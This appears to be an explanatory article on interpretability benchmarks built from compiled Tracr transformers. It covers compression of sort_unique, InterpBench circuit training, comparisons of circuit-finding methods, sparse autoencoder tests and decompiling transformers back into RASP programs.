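An attention head can only average, so the compiled model counts indirectly. In the first attention layer, each position attends equally to `bos` and to every smaller token. If there are w smaller tokens, `bos` gets 1/(1 + w) of the attention. The head writes this fraction to the residual stream, and the first MLP layer converts it back into w.

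| Token | Smaller tokens | Attention on `bos` | `target_pos` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The second attention layer carries out the last two steps, and the output is 1, 2, 3.

### Right answers from different layer outputs

Lindner and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each layer's output before and after compression. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. It was close to 1 for `frac_prevs` but stayed around 0.8 for `sort_unique`, even though the compressed model sorted almost perfectly.

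The paper traces the difference to `target_pos`. The compiled model gives this variable one dimension per position, but the compressed model uses only one and apparently stores the target position as a magnitude. (One sentence in the paper attributes this encoding to the compiled model, but a caption makes clear that it belongs to the compressed one.) The new encoding lowered the output loss but raised the per-layer loss.

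A compressed model can use a new encoding and still run the original algorithm. If it still counts the smaller tokens and uses the count to place each token, the four steps above describe it correctly, and only the "categorical" label is wrong. A model that sorted by repeatedly looking for the next larger number would run a different program. Cosine similarity can fall in either case, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

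The head must also use more than a single number to distinguish the target positions 0, 1 and 2. For a given query, an attention score is linear in what the head reads from the key. If only one number distinguished the positions, the score would rise or fall steadily with that number. The middle value could then never score highest, so one position would never get its token.

One candidate is the fraction 1/(1 + w), which is still in the stream. In an illustration that is not from the paper, position i gives each token a score of −(i + 1)²/(1 + w) − w.

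| Position | Score for w = 0 | Score for w = 1 | Score for w = 2 | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.33 | w = 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −3 | −3.33 | w = 1 |
| 2 | −9 | −5.5 | −5 | w = 2 |

The model picks the right token at every position, which it couldn't do using either number alone. Such a model would still count and then move, but it would choose the token by a calculation that isn't in the program. Whether it runs "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the program is supposed to capture.

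Researchers could test whether the trained model uses the numerical encoding by changing the stored magnitude for one token. If the token moved to the corresponding position, that magnitude would be part of the mechanism. Lindner and colleagues only inspected the layer outputs, so the encoding remains a plausible hypothesis. The 2025 experiments on a compressed sorting program don't confirm or rule it out either, because the published results include only total feature counts.

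Lindner and colleagues see the result partly as a setback. Even with all the layers frozen, training changed how the model represents a variable, so the compiler's labels are no longer guaranteed to be correct. An interpretability tool might correctly find a single numerical direction for `target_pos` in the compressed model and still fail a test based on those labels. But they also see the result as encouraging evidence that a simple method can achieve meaningful compression.

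### Training a known circuit into a new transformer

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to use the same circuits as compiled models, instead of compressing the compiled models themselves. They object that compression by a linear projection leaves the model's structure unchanged. The projection W changes the directions in the residual stream, but a component whose weights are all zero stays zero, like the two layers of `frac_prevs` that do nothing.

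Their method relies on interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input, but replaces one component's output with the output it would have on another input, called the source. Training then works as follows:

1. Match each attention head and MLP in the compiled model with a component in the same layer of the new transformer. The new transformer usually has more heads, so some have no counterpart.
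2. Draw a base input and a source input, and make the same intervention on two matched components. Penalise the new transformer if its output differs from the compiled model's.
3. Intervene on a component that has no counterpart. Penalise the new transformer if it no longer gives the correct answer for the base input.
4. Run the new transformer on the base input without any intervention, and penalise wrong answers.
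5. Repeat until the interventions in steps 2 and 3 always give the required output on a separate set of inputs.

Suppose the compiled model is `sort_unique`, the base input is 3, 1, 2 and the source input is 1, 2, 3. The first MLP layer computes the target positions, which are 0, 1, 2 for the source. Inserting these into the base run leaves every token in place, so the compiled model outputs 3, 1, 2. The new transformer must also output 3, 1, 2 when its own first MLP layer's output is replaced in the same way. This tests whether the layer carries the target positions, but allows training to produce any encoding of them. The per-layer loss in the original compression penalised any change of encoding, even a harmless one.

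Step 3 makes the method "strict". An earlier version without it produced transformers that passed the test in step 2 but did part of the computation in components outside the intended circuit.

In the 16 Tracr-based models that Gupta and colleagues evaluated, replacing a single component outside the circuit rarely changed the output. Replacing all of them at once with their average activations had a larger effect. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks then ranged from 63% to 100%. The model trained on `frac_prevs` no longer gave any output within 0.05 of the right fraction, and only 84% of its outputs were within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can put a model into states that never occur normally. But the components outside the circuit may also matter jointly, which single replacements wouldn't reveal.

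Evan Anders raised a related concern in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024). If training intervenes on only one unused component at a time, the others might come to compensate for it. Anders therefore intervened on a random subset of the unused components at each step, half of them on average. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for models they added later.

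The collection, revised in October 2025, now has 86 models. 85 implement RASP programs, and one implements a simplified circuit for working out which person in a sentence receives something. Some programs are weaker tests than others. Many of the later ones transform each token separately, for example by doubling it or checking whether it is prime, so they need no attention between positions. Anders reviewed the models available in 2024 and found that some tasks did not work as intended and others required only memorisation.

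The trained weights look much more natural than the compiled ones. For `frac_prevs`, Gupta and colleagues compared weight distributions with those of an ordinarily trained transformer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for their trained model.

### Comparing methods that search for circuits

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare methods that find circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that makes little difference when cut. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components (nodes) or connections (edges), with a penalty for keeping too many. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once. A variant with integrated gradients averages over several points to improve the estimate.

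They scored each method by the area under its ROC curve. A score of 1 means the method ranks every connection in the circuit above every connection outside it, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC has the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 56% |
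| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.03 | 54% |

The last column compares randomly chosen scores from the two methods and counts a tie as half. An earlier evaluation, based largely on circuits that people had found by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. With known circuits, ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing. Its advantage over the edge-level version is statistically significant but below the threshold for a "small" effect on the scale that Gupta and colleagues use.

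The ranking may also depend partly on how they made the models. They noticed that the gradients were very small, perhaps because they had trained the models until the interventions worked every time. Small gradients would not affect ACDC but would hurt methods that rely on gradients, although the version with integrated gradients still did well. A method's rank here may therefore not carry over to ordinary language models.

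Circuits found by hand are an uncertain standard. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, affected the output more than some components inside it. A method's results could therefore be correct even if they differ from a circuit found by hand.

### Too few features for sparse autoencoders

Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because they judged that their models, which each perform a single task, have too few features to show superposition. The benchmark solves the problem of empty components but does not provide the superposition that the original compression was meant to produce.

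Evan Anders tried to fill this gap by training several circuits into one transformer. The tasks included checking whether parentheses balance and removing repeated letters. A token at the start of each input identified the task. Each circuit had its own attention heads, but all the circuits shared the same MLPs. Anders hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

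Tasks that share an MLP don't necessarily share neurons, because training can give each task its own if the layer has enough. Anders did not have time to check whether the neurons were polysemantic or to train SAEs on the models. Anders also pointed out that if an SAE did not find the expected features, either the SAE could be at fault or the training might not have produced the intended circuits.

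An uncompressed Tracr model avoids this ambiguity because its features are known with certainty. But it has no superposition for an SAE to undo, and its empty components can make other tests too easy.

### Perfect scores on compiled models

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used SAEs to find the attention heads in a circuit. They trained a small SAE on the heads' outputs for a few examples that need the circuit and a few similar ones that don't. They then noted each head's most active SAE feature on every example. If many of a head's top features appeared only on examples that need the circuit, they counted the head as part of it.

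The method scored a perfect 1.0 on four compiled Tracr programs, including `frac_prevs` and a sorting program. It scored between about 0.82 and 0.95 at identifying heads in three circuits found by hand, two of them in GPT-2 small.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method works, because of how O'Neill and Bui made the examples that don't need the circuit. A compiled model runs only one program, so no input switches its circuit off, and they had to change the activations directly. Where a head's weight matrix was all zeros, they added random noise to the corresponding vector, and where it had nonzero entries, they set the vector to zero. The examples therefore already contained the answer the method had to find. O'Neill and Bui call the task relatively simple. Anyone with access to the weights could also have found the active heads by looking for nonzero matrices.

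Because of such shortcuts, Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as only a minimum standard. If a tool fails on a compiled model, where the mechanism is simple and fully known, the failure needs an explanation. They note that some methods might fail there because they rely on properties that only real models have.

### From weights back to programs

A harder test is to recover the whole program from the weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original program and 26% were identical to it. The compiler was useful mainly for producing training data, since no comparable collection of trained transformers with known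 programs existed.

The decompiler was trained on weights that are mostly zero, whereas gradient descent produces dense ones. Thurnherr and Riesen suggested adapting it to compressed Tracr models as a step towards ordinary transformers. For that to work, the original program must still be the correct label for the model after compression. The `sort_unique` result is a reason to check this for each model, since a decompiler trained on wrong labels would learn wrong translations.

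By February 2026, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues could extract programs from small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026). Their method, which doesn't learn from examples of compiled weights, first rewrites the transformer as an equivalent program in a dialect of RASP, using a linear approximation for layer normalisation. This program has a separate variable for every path through the network, so it can be enormous. The method then removes whatever has little effect on the output and replaces the remaining matrices with simple operations where possible. For one model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

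Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the transformer's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. They trained on short inputs and tested on inputs up to three times as long. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which they had a model that could handle the longer inputs, and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on models that could not handle longer inputs, perhaps because those models had not learned a short general algorithm.

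These transformers have no original program to compare with. The evidence for an extracted program is that it comes from the model's weights and reproduces most of the model's behaviour, but it may leave up to 10% of inputs unexplained. A compiled model can be compared directly with its source code, but only for an algorithm that a person chose in advance.

Training may well find a different program. Huang and colleagues' sorting transformer writes out the sorted list one number at a time. The program they extracted from it looks for numbers larger than the last one written and favours the smallest of them. Unlike `sort_unique`, it never computes a target position.
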